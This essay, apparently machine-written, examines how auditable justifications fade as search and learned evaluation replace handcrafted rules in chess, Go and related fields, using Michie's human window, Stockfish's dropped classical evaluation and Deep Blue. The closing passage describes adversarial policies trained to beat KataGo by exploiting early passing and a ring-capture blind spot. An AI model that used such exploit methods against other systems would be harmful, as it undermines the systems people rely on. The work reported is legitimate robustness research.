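# What happens to auditable justifications when search replaces handcrafted heuristics

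## What an auditable justification is

Chess programs choose moves by scoring positions. Suppose one program prints "extra pawn +1.0, exposed king -0.4" for a position, and another prints only "+0.6". The totals agree, and both programs may well play the same move, but a person can check individual terms only in the first printout. Anyone who knows the rules can count the pawns, and a strong player can look at the king and argue that the penalty should be 0.8, not 0.4, which would reduce the advantage to 0.2.

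For decades programmers wrote the terms of the score themselves, but the strongest programs no longer work that way. Since version 15.1 of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, a score of +1 has represented a likelihood of winning instead of one pawn, and in version 16.1 the developers removed its hand-written evaluation. Go programs, logic solvers, compilers and theorem provers have changed in related ways, some more than others. The most successful systems rely less on rules that people wrote and could read, and more on trying huge numbers of possibilities and on scores learned from data. Their greater strength does not settle whether an outsider still has good grounds for accepting what they produce.

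### Rules, search and learned scores

A *handcrafted heuristic* is a decision rule that people wrote in terms they can read, such as "a rook on an open file is worth a little extra" (an open file is a column with no pawns). A traditional chess program scores a position by combining many such rules in a sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures a feature, such as the difference in pawns, and each w is that feature's weight. In the printout above, the two products are +1.0 and -0.4.

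*Search* means trying many candidates and keeping those that do best on a score or check. The candidates may be chess moves, assignments of values to variables, whole programs or steps in a proof. Search worked alongside handcrafted rules for a long time before the balance shifted towards search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, as combining formalised expert knowledge with heuristic search.

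A *learned evaluation* is a score computed by a neural network trained on data, rather than by rules a person wrote. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sums. The outputs of the intermediate layers are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the final output fits the data. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, but a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a chess player would recognise, so reading these numbers is not enough to know the reasons for a score.

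An *auditable justification* is a reason for accepting an output that someone other than the system can inspect and check. The maker's reputation does not qualify, since nobody can inspect it in the output, and a fluent explanation qualifies only if it commits the system to something that could turn out false. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a medical example of such an explanation. In 2020, Khincha and colleagues had built a tool that looked for Covid-19 in chest X-rays, using neural networks to pick out clinical features and a decision tree to combine them. For one image, the tool printed "not Covid" and listed its reasons, including a low probability of air-space opacification, which shows up as cloudy patches in the lung. A senior radiologist replied that the list left out an opacity in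 the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist could see where the reasons were faulty, and Baskar and colleagues treat this refutation as a sign that the explanation was intelligible.

### Three things an auditor may want to know

"Can anyone check this system?" combines three questions, which an arithmetic example can separate. Suppose a program receives the number 9,991 and returns the factorization 97 × 103.

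If a program outputs 97 and 103 as the factors of 9,991, an auditor can confirm that the output is correct by multiplying them, without knowing anything about the program.

To find out how a program arrived at 97 as a factor of 9,991, an auditor needs its code or a record of its run. The program may have divided 9,991 by one prime number after another until 97 left no remainder, or it may have looked the answer up. Multiplying 97 by 103 confirms the answer in either case, but doesn't show which method the program used.

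One kind of justification explains why an answer is correct in a way that helps with the next case. For example, 9,991 is 100² - 3², and a² - b² always equals (a - b)(a + b), so 9,991 is 97 × 103. Someone who has seen this can factor 3,599 in their head, because it is 60² - 1², or 59 × 61. The program may have found its answer another way, so an explanation can be true and useful without describing how the system reached its answer.

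These are questions of correctness, cause and understanding, and a good answer to one may not answer the other two. Which one matters depends on who is asking. A bank that relies on a calculation may care only about correctness. An accident investigator wants the cause. A chess grandmaster preparing for a match wants understanding. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino remark that a computer probably won't convince a grandmaster merely by displaying a stronger move than the one the grandmaster has in mind, but it might by giving reasons.

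The five fields differ a lot in what an outsider can check, even on correctness alone. Two of the fields are SAT solving and compilers. A SAT solver tries to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true, or reports that no such assignment exists. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions and rewrites it along the way so that it runs faster.

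| Field | What the system delivers | What an outsider can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A move and a score | The exact result, when few enough pieces remain for a complete table; otherwise the program's record over many games | Whether this move is the best one on a full board |
| Go | A move and an estimated chance of winning | The program's record over many games | Whether this move is the best one |
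| SAT solving | An assignment, or the answer "none exists" | The assignment, by substitution; "none exists", if a certificate comes with it | Whether a person could grasp why |
| Compilers | A faster version of a program | Speed, by measurement; sameness of behaviour, where a proof or a checker covers the change | Whether a still faster version exists |
| Theorem proving | A proof in a formal language | Every step, with a checker | Whether the formal statement is the claim people had in mind |

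A certificate is an object that comes with an answer and lets a simple program confirm the answer without relying on the solver. A checker is a program that tests a certificate or a formal proof.

### Michie's human window

The worry that people might be unable to audit machines' decisions is older than the neural networks that now provoke it. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence in Edinburgh and Glasgow, addressed it in his definition of an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, such a system must give good advice and must also explain and justify its decisions on demand. A program that decides well but cannot do this may have great value, but Michie put it in another category. To explain a decision, an expert system simply displayed the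 sequence of rules that had produced it.

Michie had seen the alternative in chess. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had completely worked out the ending of king and queen against king and rook and stored it as a table of about 4 million positions with the best play for both sides. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, and masters can ordinarily force the win against any human defender. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to win against the table's defence. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply any. The table held moves but nothing like a goal or a theme, and in Michie's words, quoted by van Emden and Vellino, "The program has no conceptual interface."

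Van Emden and Vellino use the same ending to show what Michie meant by a *human window*. Programs can play it perfectly with very different trade-offs between memory and calculation. Thompson's table is at one extreme. A person could print it like a telephone directory and play perfectly by looking up each position, so the method is human-executable. But the table is too shallow for a person to follow, because no entry hints at why its move is good. At the other extreme is a very short program that contains only the rules of chess and plays every line through to the end. It is human-intelligible, since a person can read it and confirm that it is right. But it is not human-executable, because the calculation is too deep for human short-term memory, which fails after a few layers of moves and replies.

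Some programs fall between the extremes. They group positions into classes and attach a move to each class, or they divide the ending into stages, each with a goal a player can state and a short search to reach it. Some of these programs are both intelligible and executable, and that overlap is the window. Baskar and colleagues trace the idea to Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1982) and describe the window's limits as biological, because the brain can store only so much and calculate only so fast.

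Michie was concerned more with supervision than with chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill in which hot slabs pass through a series of rollers, each of which must run faster than the one before. The company kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer, but they could make no sense of the line's behaviour under automatic control, so they had no basis for deciding when to intervene. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was running as intended. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they needed to.

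A system can consist entirely of rules and still fall outside the window, as a case reported by Michie shows. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan took the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight and used a program to learn when the knight's side is lost within three single moves. From 715 examples described by 49 attributes, the program took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree of 84 yes-or-no tests. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write in months of work, and ran five times faster. A chess master found it "completely opaque", even though every test used an attribute that Quinlan had worked out by hand. Michie did not think ordinary hand-written software was free of this problem either. A two-year study for the European Economic Community had found its opacity "worrying enough".

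In the 1970s a group at the University of Illinois produced two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one by questioning the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen and the other by having a program induce rules from 307 diagnosed plants. On 376 new plants, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 percent of the time, and 93 percent after he had worked to improve them. The program's rules got one plant wrong, and Jacobsen adopted them as his own reference material. So a rulebase can fall within the window whether a person or a machine wrote it, as long as an expert can understand it and check it mentally. Those were Michie's two tests for a finished rulebase.

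In 1988 Michie turned this into a scale for machine learning. A weak system improves its performance as it receives more data. A strong one must also communicate what it has learned in a form people can understand, and an ultra-strong one must teach people well enough to improve their own performance. A weak system can still be highly skilled. *Learning to Play* (2026) places AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that defeated top professionals, at the weak level, along with most of modern machine learning.

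If a justification is required to teach, we can test whether people understand it by showing it to them and measuring whether they do better, without relying on anyone's feeling of insight. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports trials that gave learners machine-induced rules. The paper defines a "cognitive window" by two measurable bounds. Learners given rules inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those given rules outside it did significantly worse than people with no help. A correct explanation can therefore do harm if it is too hard to use, which is a reason not to assume that every printed explanation helps the auditor.

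Michie also saw that a window might not always exist. In a lecture in Edmonton during the 1989 computer chess championship, he argued that machine strategies are not necessarily explainable and discussed how far people can understand solutions at all (Michie, 1989).

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Michie wanted designers to find the human window for a task and build inside it. Thirty years later, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton explained why the field had mostly done the opposite. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into programs. This always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but in the long run progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation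 getting steadily cheaper, and adds that encoding human knowledge takes time away from developing methods that could use the extra computation.

The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Learning had played little part in the chess victory. Search and learned evaluation are thus separate ways for a program to become less readable. A system can search far beyond what a person could follow while using rules that a person wrote, or it can use a learned score with hardly any search.

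Sutton concludes that programs built around "how we think we think" are eventually outperformed. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that designers should supply only the general methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. The essay relies on a handful of selected successes, so it is better evidence for a tendency than for a law. It also considers only performance and does not discuss whether anyone can check what the winning systems produce.

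Sutton's lesson still bears directly on Michie's project. Van Emden and Vellino show that when memory and processing are both expensive, the cheapest way to play a chess ending lies somewhere between storing the giant table and doing the full calculation, which is also where the humanly meaningful concepts are. Cost therefore once pushed designers towards those concepts. But van Emden and Vellino concede that every computer now on the market can store the whole table for such an ending. The falling price of computation, which drives Sutton's lesson, also removed a reason for programs to resemble human thought.

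### The argument that something was lost

Put Michie's worry together with Sutton's history and an argument follows:

1. Handcrafted rules gave reasons that people could check, and the system acted on those reasons.
2. The stronger systems give no such reasons.
3. Nothing else that these systems produce gives an outsider a checkable ground.
4. Explanations that people recover afterwards do not identify what drove the decision.

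Therefore the stronger systems are harder to audit.

Under the opening premise, a program's reasons must be checkable, and the program must have actually used them to decide. The second condition is needed because a program could print sensible reasons and decide on some other basis. Michie's expert systems met it by construction, because the rules they displayed were the ones they had applied. Whether any other program meets it depends on how that program works.

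The argument depends most on the claim that nothing else is checkable. This is also its most vulnerable premise, because it is a universal claim about five quite different fields. If an outsider can verify even one other kind of object in a field, the claim fails for that field but not for the others. The premise about recovered explanations addresses a different objection, that researchers can restore the missing reasons by finding familiar concepts inside a trained network. It requires a *faithful explanation*, one that identifies what produced the decision rather than something that only accompanies it.

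Finally, the conclusion does not specify which kind of audit has become harder. If it is about correctness, it is false wherever an outsider can test answers directly, however opaque the system that found them. But even a perfect test of correctness would not refute a claim about cause or understanding.

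## What the handcrafted chess evaluation explained

Chess offers the strongest support for the first premise, that handcrafted rules gave checkable reasons and the system acted on them. Programmers wrote those rules in the vocabulary of chess books. But a chess program first looks ahead along many lines of moves and replies, then applies the rules to the positions where those lines stop, not to the moves it is choosing between.

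### Looking ahead

The standard way to look ahead is *alpha-beta search*. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account of the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, includes a version that fits on a page. The procedure receives a position and the number of half-moves (moves by one side) still to look ahead. If the number is zero, it calls the evaluation in a single line of code and returns the score. Otherwise it tries each legal move, runs itself on the resulting position with the number reduced by one, and keeps the best result. It flips the sign of the score at every level, because a good score for one side is a bad score for the other.

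A toy engine with four rules is enough to show the consequences. The weights below come from Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, the file that held the engine's handcrafted evaluation, in a version from 2022. In the middle of the game, a rook on an open file earned 49 points in the program's internal units. A knight on an outpost, a square that a pawn protects and no enemy pawn can attack, earned 54. A bishop on a long diagonal earned 45, and an attack on an undefended enemy piece earned 72. Suppose that White can move a rook to an open file or a knight to an outpost, that material is level, and that the engine looks one half-move ahead for each side. It examines the lines in this order:

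| White's move | Black's reply | Terms at the end of the line | Sum for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to open file | Quiet pawn move | +49 | +49 |
| Rook to open file | Bishop to long diagonal | +49 - 45 | +4 |
| Knight to outpost | Attack on an undefended piece | +54 - 72 | -18 |
| Knight to outpost | Quiet pawn move | (the engine stops before this line) | none |

If the engine scored positions straight after White's move, it would choose the knight move, by 54 to 49. Once it takes Black's replies into account, it chooses the rook move. Black's best reply to the rook move leaves White with +4. The first reply the engine scores for the knight move leaves White with -18, and no other reply could raise that score, so the engine drops the knight move without scoring the last line. Alpha-beta search skips large parts of the tree in this way without changing the chosen move.

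The engine's score for its chosen move breaks down into "rook on open file +49, Black's bishop on long diagonal -45". Anyone can check that both terms are right, but they describe a position that is not yet on the board, and neither involves the knight. The engine chose the move by comparing lines, and this sum covers only one of them. To see why the engine passed over a knight move worth 54 points, a player needs the line in which Black attacks the loose piece.

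Deep Blue made the same comparison across too many positions for anyone to follow. According to Campbell and colleagues, a three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and they estimate that forcing lines could run to about 40. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second, or more than 20 billion in three minutes. A person could have checked the arithmetic at any one of those positions, but a repeat of the search might have explored different lines, because these depended partly on the processors' timing and how they shared the work. Campbell and colleagues mention this mainly as a debugging problem, but it would also have made the search harder to audit.

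### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue's evaluation of the position at the end of each line was "essentially a sum of feature values". Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team created or tuned the large majority of features and weights by hand. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team redesigned the evaluation, adding some features to fix specific problems seen in that match and in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team could point to the play that had prompted each of these added features.

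In Deep Blue, the textbook maxim about putting rooks on open files had become a table of 192 entries for each side. The chip chose the entry for a file by checking whether an enemy pawn stood there, whether the side's own pawn stood there, which of four kinds of obstacle was in the way, how many rooks were not stuck behind their own pawns, and how close the file was to the centre. The entry gave a base value, plus two settings that determined how much of it also counted towards an attack on the enemy king. If a pawn on the file could capture an enemy pawn, the chip treated it as half transparent and gave a rook behind it about half the value of a clear file. Campbell and colleagues call this refinement critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

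A club player could follow any one of these conditions, but following them all together is harder because the evaluation had 8,096 table entries. The feature values also did not always suit the positions they scored, because Deep Blue set them at the start of each search to fit the position then on the board. It rescaled some of them as pieces came off, but others stayed fixed even if a line traded queens, and the team conceded that these could end up "with less than ideal values".

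Some of Deep Blue's opening moves had a different basis, a database of 700,000 games. The machine gave moves a bonus of up to half a pawn according to how often grandmasters had played them, how strong those players were and how well they had done. When one move's bonus far exceeded the others', the machine could play it without searching.

Game 2 is the best-known case of someone demanding an explanation for a chess machine's play. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that one bishop move astonished Kasparov, who suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat, who worked on game-playing programs, found the move easy to explain. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three. The search first favored a queen move that won material, but that move's score dropped as the search continued, because Kasparov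 would get a lot in return. The bishop move kept the gain without the concessions. Later in the game, Deep Blue allowed a draw by perpetual check, which Kasparov missed. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the sequence was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search to find.

Most of this good explanation concerns the search: which move came first, when its score fell and how far ahead the machine had looked. It draws on the handcrafted features where the machine had to weigh material against position. Kasparov had access to neither part. IBM agreed to seal the machine's daily printouts but did not promise to show them to him.

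### Weights that won games

The reasons for including a feature can be quite different from the reasons for its weight. Chess players can argue about whether an exposed king matters, but it is much harder to argue from chess knowledge that the penalty should be 0.4 pawns rather than 0.8. The Deep Blue team set weights mostly by judgement. When they tried an automatic method on the weights for pawns sheltering the king, they found that their own values had been systematically too low.

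Stockfish's developers went further and tuned the weights by having the engine play against itself. *Stockfish's Tuning Method* (Kiiski, 2011) describes the procedure. If a weight stands at 100, a copy of the engine with the weight at 80 plays a copy with it at 120. If the second copy wins, the weight rises to 100.04, and the process repeats. Kiiski varied 7 to 35 weights at a time, in random directions, over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games. The engine gained 40 to 70 Elo rating points. A player rated 100 Elo above an opponent is expected to score about 64 percent against them.

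Kiiski calls the method practical but "not mathematically very sound". The most important weights move towards good values, while the less important ones take "a random walk", so the engine eventually gets weaker and someone has to stop the process at a suitable moment. Some of the resulting numbers therefore depend heavily on chance. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180714-0613* (2018) records a later round of tuning that adjusted weights for kings and pawns over 2 million games. The contributor who ran it did not know whether the new values were close to optimal, and noticed that some seemed to be correlated. If raising one weight can make up for lowering another, a chess player can't learn what either feature is worth from its weight alone.

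By 2022 the source code itself listed such grounds. Stockfish measured the danger to a king by adding up about a dozen quantities, and the developers had noted an approximate Elo value next to most of them. Each weakly defended square near the king added 183 to the danger ("~15 Elo"). If the attacker had no queen, the danger fell by 873 ("~24 Elo"). Once the total passed 100, the engine squared it and divided by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. One more weakly defended square raised the penalty by 26 points when the danger stood at 200, and by 97 points when it stood at 1,000.

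Anyone who can read the file can redo this calculation, which is an advantage over a network. A critic could argue in chess terms that the penalty for a weak square was too high, but Stockfish's developers would settle the dispute by playing thousands of games, because they justified each weight by how well the engine played with it.

### The network arrives

In August 2020 the Stockfish project announced a second way of scoring positions, a small neural network called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers had first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of redoing it all. This makes the network fast enough for a deep search on an ordinary processor. In a test of 60,000 quick games, the version with the network took 63 percent of the points against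 the version without it, a lead of about 93 Elo.

Stockfish used the same alpha-beta search with both evaluations. Like Deep Blue, it had always searched, and the developers changed only how it scored the positions at the end of each line. AlphaZero (Silver et al., 2017) had replaced alpha-beta search as well. Stockfish's developers trained the network on the scores that millions of positions had received after a search of moderate depth, so its score for a position is partly a prediction of what a search would find there.

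For nearly three years Stockfish contained both the handcrafted evaluation and a neural network. By the 2022 version, it used the handcrafted evaluation by default only where one side had a decisive advantage and several pieces remained, because there its speed made up for being what a line in the code called "much less accurate". Users could still request an explanation of a position, and Stockfish would print thirteen named terms, including mobility, king safety and threats, followed by the network's score and a final score. The terms were as easy to check as ever, and the heading correctly attributed them to the "classical eval". But in most positions the final score came from the network, so a user who read the terms as the reasons for Stockfish's move would usually have been wrong.

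Stockfish's developers deleted the old evaluation in July 2023. The accompanying note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, describes it as "probably the best of its class" but unimportant for the engine's strength. The old evaluation made up roughly 25 percent of the code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo without it. The largest loss corresponds to taking 49.7 percent of the points instead of 50. The change reached users in version 16.1, which used a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions.

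According to the same note, the developers had kept the old code partly in the hope that it would suggest further inputs for the network or the search, but this "did not materialize". This is only weak evidence that the network had already learned everything the old terms contained, because the note does not describe any attempts to use the code this way.

Hand-designed inputs later helped the network. Version 18, released in 2026, includes inputs that show which pieces attack which others. *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025), a forum thread that reproduces the developers' description, says the effort took over half a year. Stockfish announced that version 19 removed some of these inputs as redundant and added new ones for pairs of pawns. A person still decides that threats are worth looking at, but in the old evaluation a person could also look up how much each threat counted.

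### The users who objected

Some users wanted the old evaluation back. In *Bad idea of the community*, ZamChess passed on a protest by Andrea Manzo, who develops the Stockfish-based engine ShashChess. Manzo argued that the old evaluation already played better than any human and had about a dozen factors that matched those in strategy books. A trainer could switch factors off to imitate a weaker player, and a student could compare the two evaluations to see where human understanding ended and the "inhuman" began. He considered the network a black box, and wrote that "the computer speaks Arabic even for Carlsen", meaning the former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

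In the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a Stockfish contributor who writes as syzygy replied that he had never known anyone to consider the handcrafted evaluation human-like. He said "it was always typical computer play", though it improved every year. If the network broke old strategic principles and won, he argued, students could start rewriting the textbooks. He added that the old versions and their source code were still available, and that the official engine had never let users adjust the weights.

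Manzo and syzygy were partly arguing about different things. The terms had familiar names, as Manzo said, but they did not produce familiar play, as syzygy said, because a search through millions of positions per second will find moves that no human would, however it scores them. Manzo's strongest case was for teaching, where it matters little whether the terms caused the move as long as the student learns from the comparison. He reported that grandmasters he knew found the method very useful, but offered no measurements. The practice continued after the deletion, since ShashChess kept the old evaluation for its training mode.

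In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion among users and developers, one participant objected that the change would have failed the project's own standards for an ordinary simplification. Stockfish's current guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, says that the project tries to reject simplifications that lose Elo. Someone replied that the second network did the old evaluation's job and was worth more Elo. Syzygy called the deletion a judgement call by the maintainers, who had a lot of code to maintain for little gain. Some people defended readability, but the developers' note does not list it as a consideration.

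### How far the premise holds

The handcrafted evaluation explained the score a classical engine gave to a single position, but not its choice of move. The engine calculated the score by adding up the terms, so a person with the source code could repeat the addition and dispute any feature in chess language. To choose a move, however, Stockfish searched millions of lines, and a list of terms covered only the evaluation at the end of one of them. By contrast, when one of Michie's expert systems displayed the rules it had applied, those rules accounted for its entire decision.

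A chess engine can also justify its choice of move by showing a line of play, which does not depend on readable evaluation terms. If a player asks why White should not put the knight on the outpost, the best answer is Black's reply, which attacks the undefended piece. The player can check this answer by setting up the position and looking for a way out. Deep Blue's search kept track of the best play it had found for both sides, and any alpha-beta engine can show such a line, whether rules or a network scored the final position.

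How much harder Stockfish became to audit after the 2023 change therefore depends on where the line ends. If it ends in checkmate or the loss of a queen, the player can see the point without an evaluation. But many lines end in a quiet position with level material, where one side is only slightly better. The old Stockfish scored such a position by adding up terms such as mobility and king safety, so anyone could see which terms produced the advantage and check the sum. The current version gives only a number, which the player has to accept or test by playing on from the position.

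## What Go programs offer in place of reasons

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones form a chain, and the empty points next to it are called liberties. The opponent captures the chain, removing it from the board, by filling its last liberty. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that a group enclosing two separate spaces, or eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both.

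Programmers used to write Go programs in this vocabulary. GNU Go, a free program from the handcrafted era, first analyses which groups are in danger, then lists candidate moves and values each one for territory, captures and strategic effects. It labels moves in terms any club player would understand. According to the manual, it can mark a move as connecting or cutting groups, expanding territory, or taking a vital point for life and death.

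Many candidate moves come from patterns that people drew by hand. In one example from the GNU Go manual, an enemy stone is wedged between two friendly stones, and the pattern proposes a move next to the wedge. Before GNU Go accepts that this move connects the two stones, it tries the move out, lets the enemy stone extend, and tests whether it can capture the extended stones. If it can't, it connects on one side and tests whether the enemy can safely cut on the other. Go players call this looking ahead "reading".

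GNU Go fits the first premise, that the system acted on reasons people could check, better than Stockfish ever did. Stockfish's readable terms described positions at the ends of long lines of play. GNU Go did not look ahead over the full board, so its labels applied to the moves it was choosing between, and the labels' values helped determine which one it played. A player who doubted a "connect" label could check it by looking for a way to cut. But the program was weak. Fortune (2016) reported that human champions had generally beaten Go programs easily until AlphaGo.

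### From random games to KataGo

Nobody managed to write a quick scoring formula for Go as good as the ones for chess. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a method that didn't need one, *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, a program played the game out from there many times with largely random moves and counted how often each side won. It stored the results in a tree of moves and replies, and ran more of its later trials on the moves that had done well.

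AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. One, trained on games between strong human players, estimated how likely each move was. Another estimated the chance of winning from a position. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui. Fortune called this the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

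AlphaZero then dropped both the human games and the random ones. It learned by playing itself, using a single network that gave both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. KataGo, an open-source program, took the same approach with far less computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo needed 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors to overtake ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero that had used thousands of processors for two weeks. KataGo still used some human knowledge, including an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board.

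### How the search picks the next move to explore

Each step of the search starts from the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result feeds into the averages of all the moves that led there. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for choosing a move at each point on the way down. In slightly simplified notation, the search follows the move with the highest

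value + α × prior × √N / (1 + n).

The value is the average estimate over all the positions explored so far after that move. The prior is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N counts the visits to all moves in the position, n counts the visits to this one, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, so a high prior can get a move examined, but the search turns to other moves if the results are poor. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest total.

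Suppose a position has three plausible moves and the search has made 100 visits. Values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and α is 1.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.085 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.35 | 28 | 0.48 | 0.35 × 10 / 29 = 0.121 | 0.601 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.05 × 10 / 3 = 0.167 | 0.627 |

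The search explores C next, although C has the lowest prior and the lowest average. If the network gives the new position 0.40, C's average drops to 0.44 and its total to 0.566, and the next visit goes to A. If the network gives it 0.70, C's average rises to 0.54 and its total to 0.666, so the search returns to C. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, which after these 100 visits would be A.

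Alpha-beta search can drop a move as soon as it finds one good enough reply. In Monte Carlo tree search, a strong reply lowers a move's average value only gradually, as the search visits that reply more often. If the network undervalues the reply and gives it a low prior, the search may rarely visit it.

### Move 37 and move 79

A Go program of this kind can show its user each candidate move's prior, visit count and win estimate, along with a main line, the most likely sequence of moves and replies according to the search. Users can also step through variations themselves. KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental feature for this. If a user steps into a variation and the search finds a strong move it had missed, the program can retain that finding when the user returns to the earlier position.

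AlphaGo's most famous move shows how much a reader can learn from such a record. On move 37 of the second game against Lee, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of his. Go players conventionally thought this gave the opponent too much territory, and some commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind's researchers later reported that the network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

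If the search used that figure as its prior, the rule above shows how unusual the choice was. With α at 1, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 visits to other moves, and 0.1 after a million. AlphaGo's settings were different, but any move with such a low prior starts far behind the others and must keep scoring well once the search reaches it to be chosen. A reader could therefore learn from the record that strong players rarely choose this move and that the network rated the resulting positions highly, but not what the move was for. Professionals later explained it in terms of influence over the centre, but nothing in the record confirms that AlphaGo's networks relied on anything similar.

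Two games later, the same kind of record was badly wrong. Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote that the network's win estimate was about 70 percent at that point and collapsed only around move 87. Fortune (2016) reports that Hassabis called the loss a valuable way to find the program's weaknesses.

The win estimate also depends on who is playing. KataGo's network learns to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself, so its estimate is a forecast for two players of KataGo's strength. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 percent chance of winning. He won it by 11.5 points, but he had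 lost the first game. Shin had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds.

Language models can supply the missing words, though not reliably. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents a model that comments on positions much as a teacher would. One sample comment praises a white move for "attack while defending oneself" and for resonating with an earlier stone. The paper concedes that the model sometimes misuses Go terms and that its remarks are hard to evaluate. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-based Go agent could tell if a move gives atari, meaning that it leaves a group with exactly one liberty. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The agent got both right in 14.6 percent of pairs and answered "atari" both times in 58.1 percent. Anyone can catch that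 error by counting liberties, but it is much harder to say what would refute a claim that two stones resonate.

### What a winning record is evidence of

Strong Go programs have long track records. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on about 2 million games between versions of the program, and anyone can download the networks and play more. This record is an auditable justification, so it counts against the premise that these systems produce nothing else an outsider can check. But it covers only the opponents the program has faced. If a program plays 1,000 games without a loss, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it loses fewer than about 3 games in 1,000, provided that future opponents resemble past ones. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo's networks play only each other.

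Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against an opponent unlike any in its record, a second program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary learned only from its own moves in their games. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. The researchers could feed any position to that network but could not read its weights. They started with weak early versions of KataGo, then used stronger ones as the adversary improved.

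The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use, stray enemy stones that KataGo had not yet cleared away cost it territory. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules and was set up to play by them, in reply to the possible objection that this is a technicality because human players would have agreed that those stones were dead. When they then blocked early passing in KataGo's code, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

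So they trained another adversary, which found a flaw in KataGo's play itself. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

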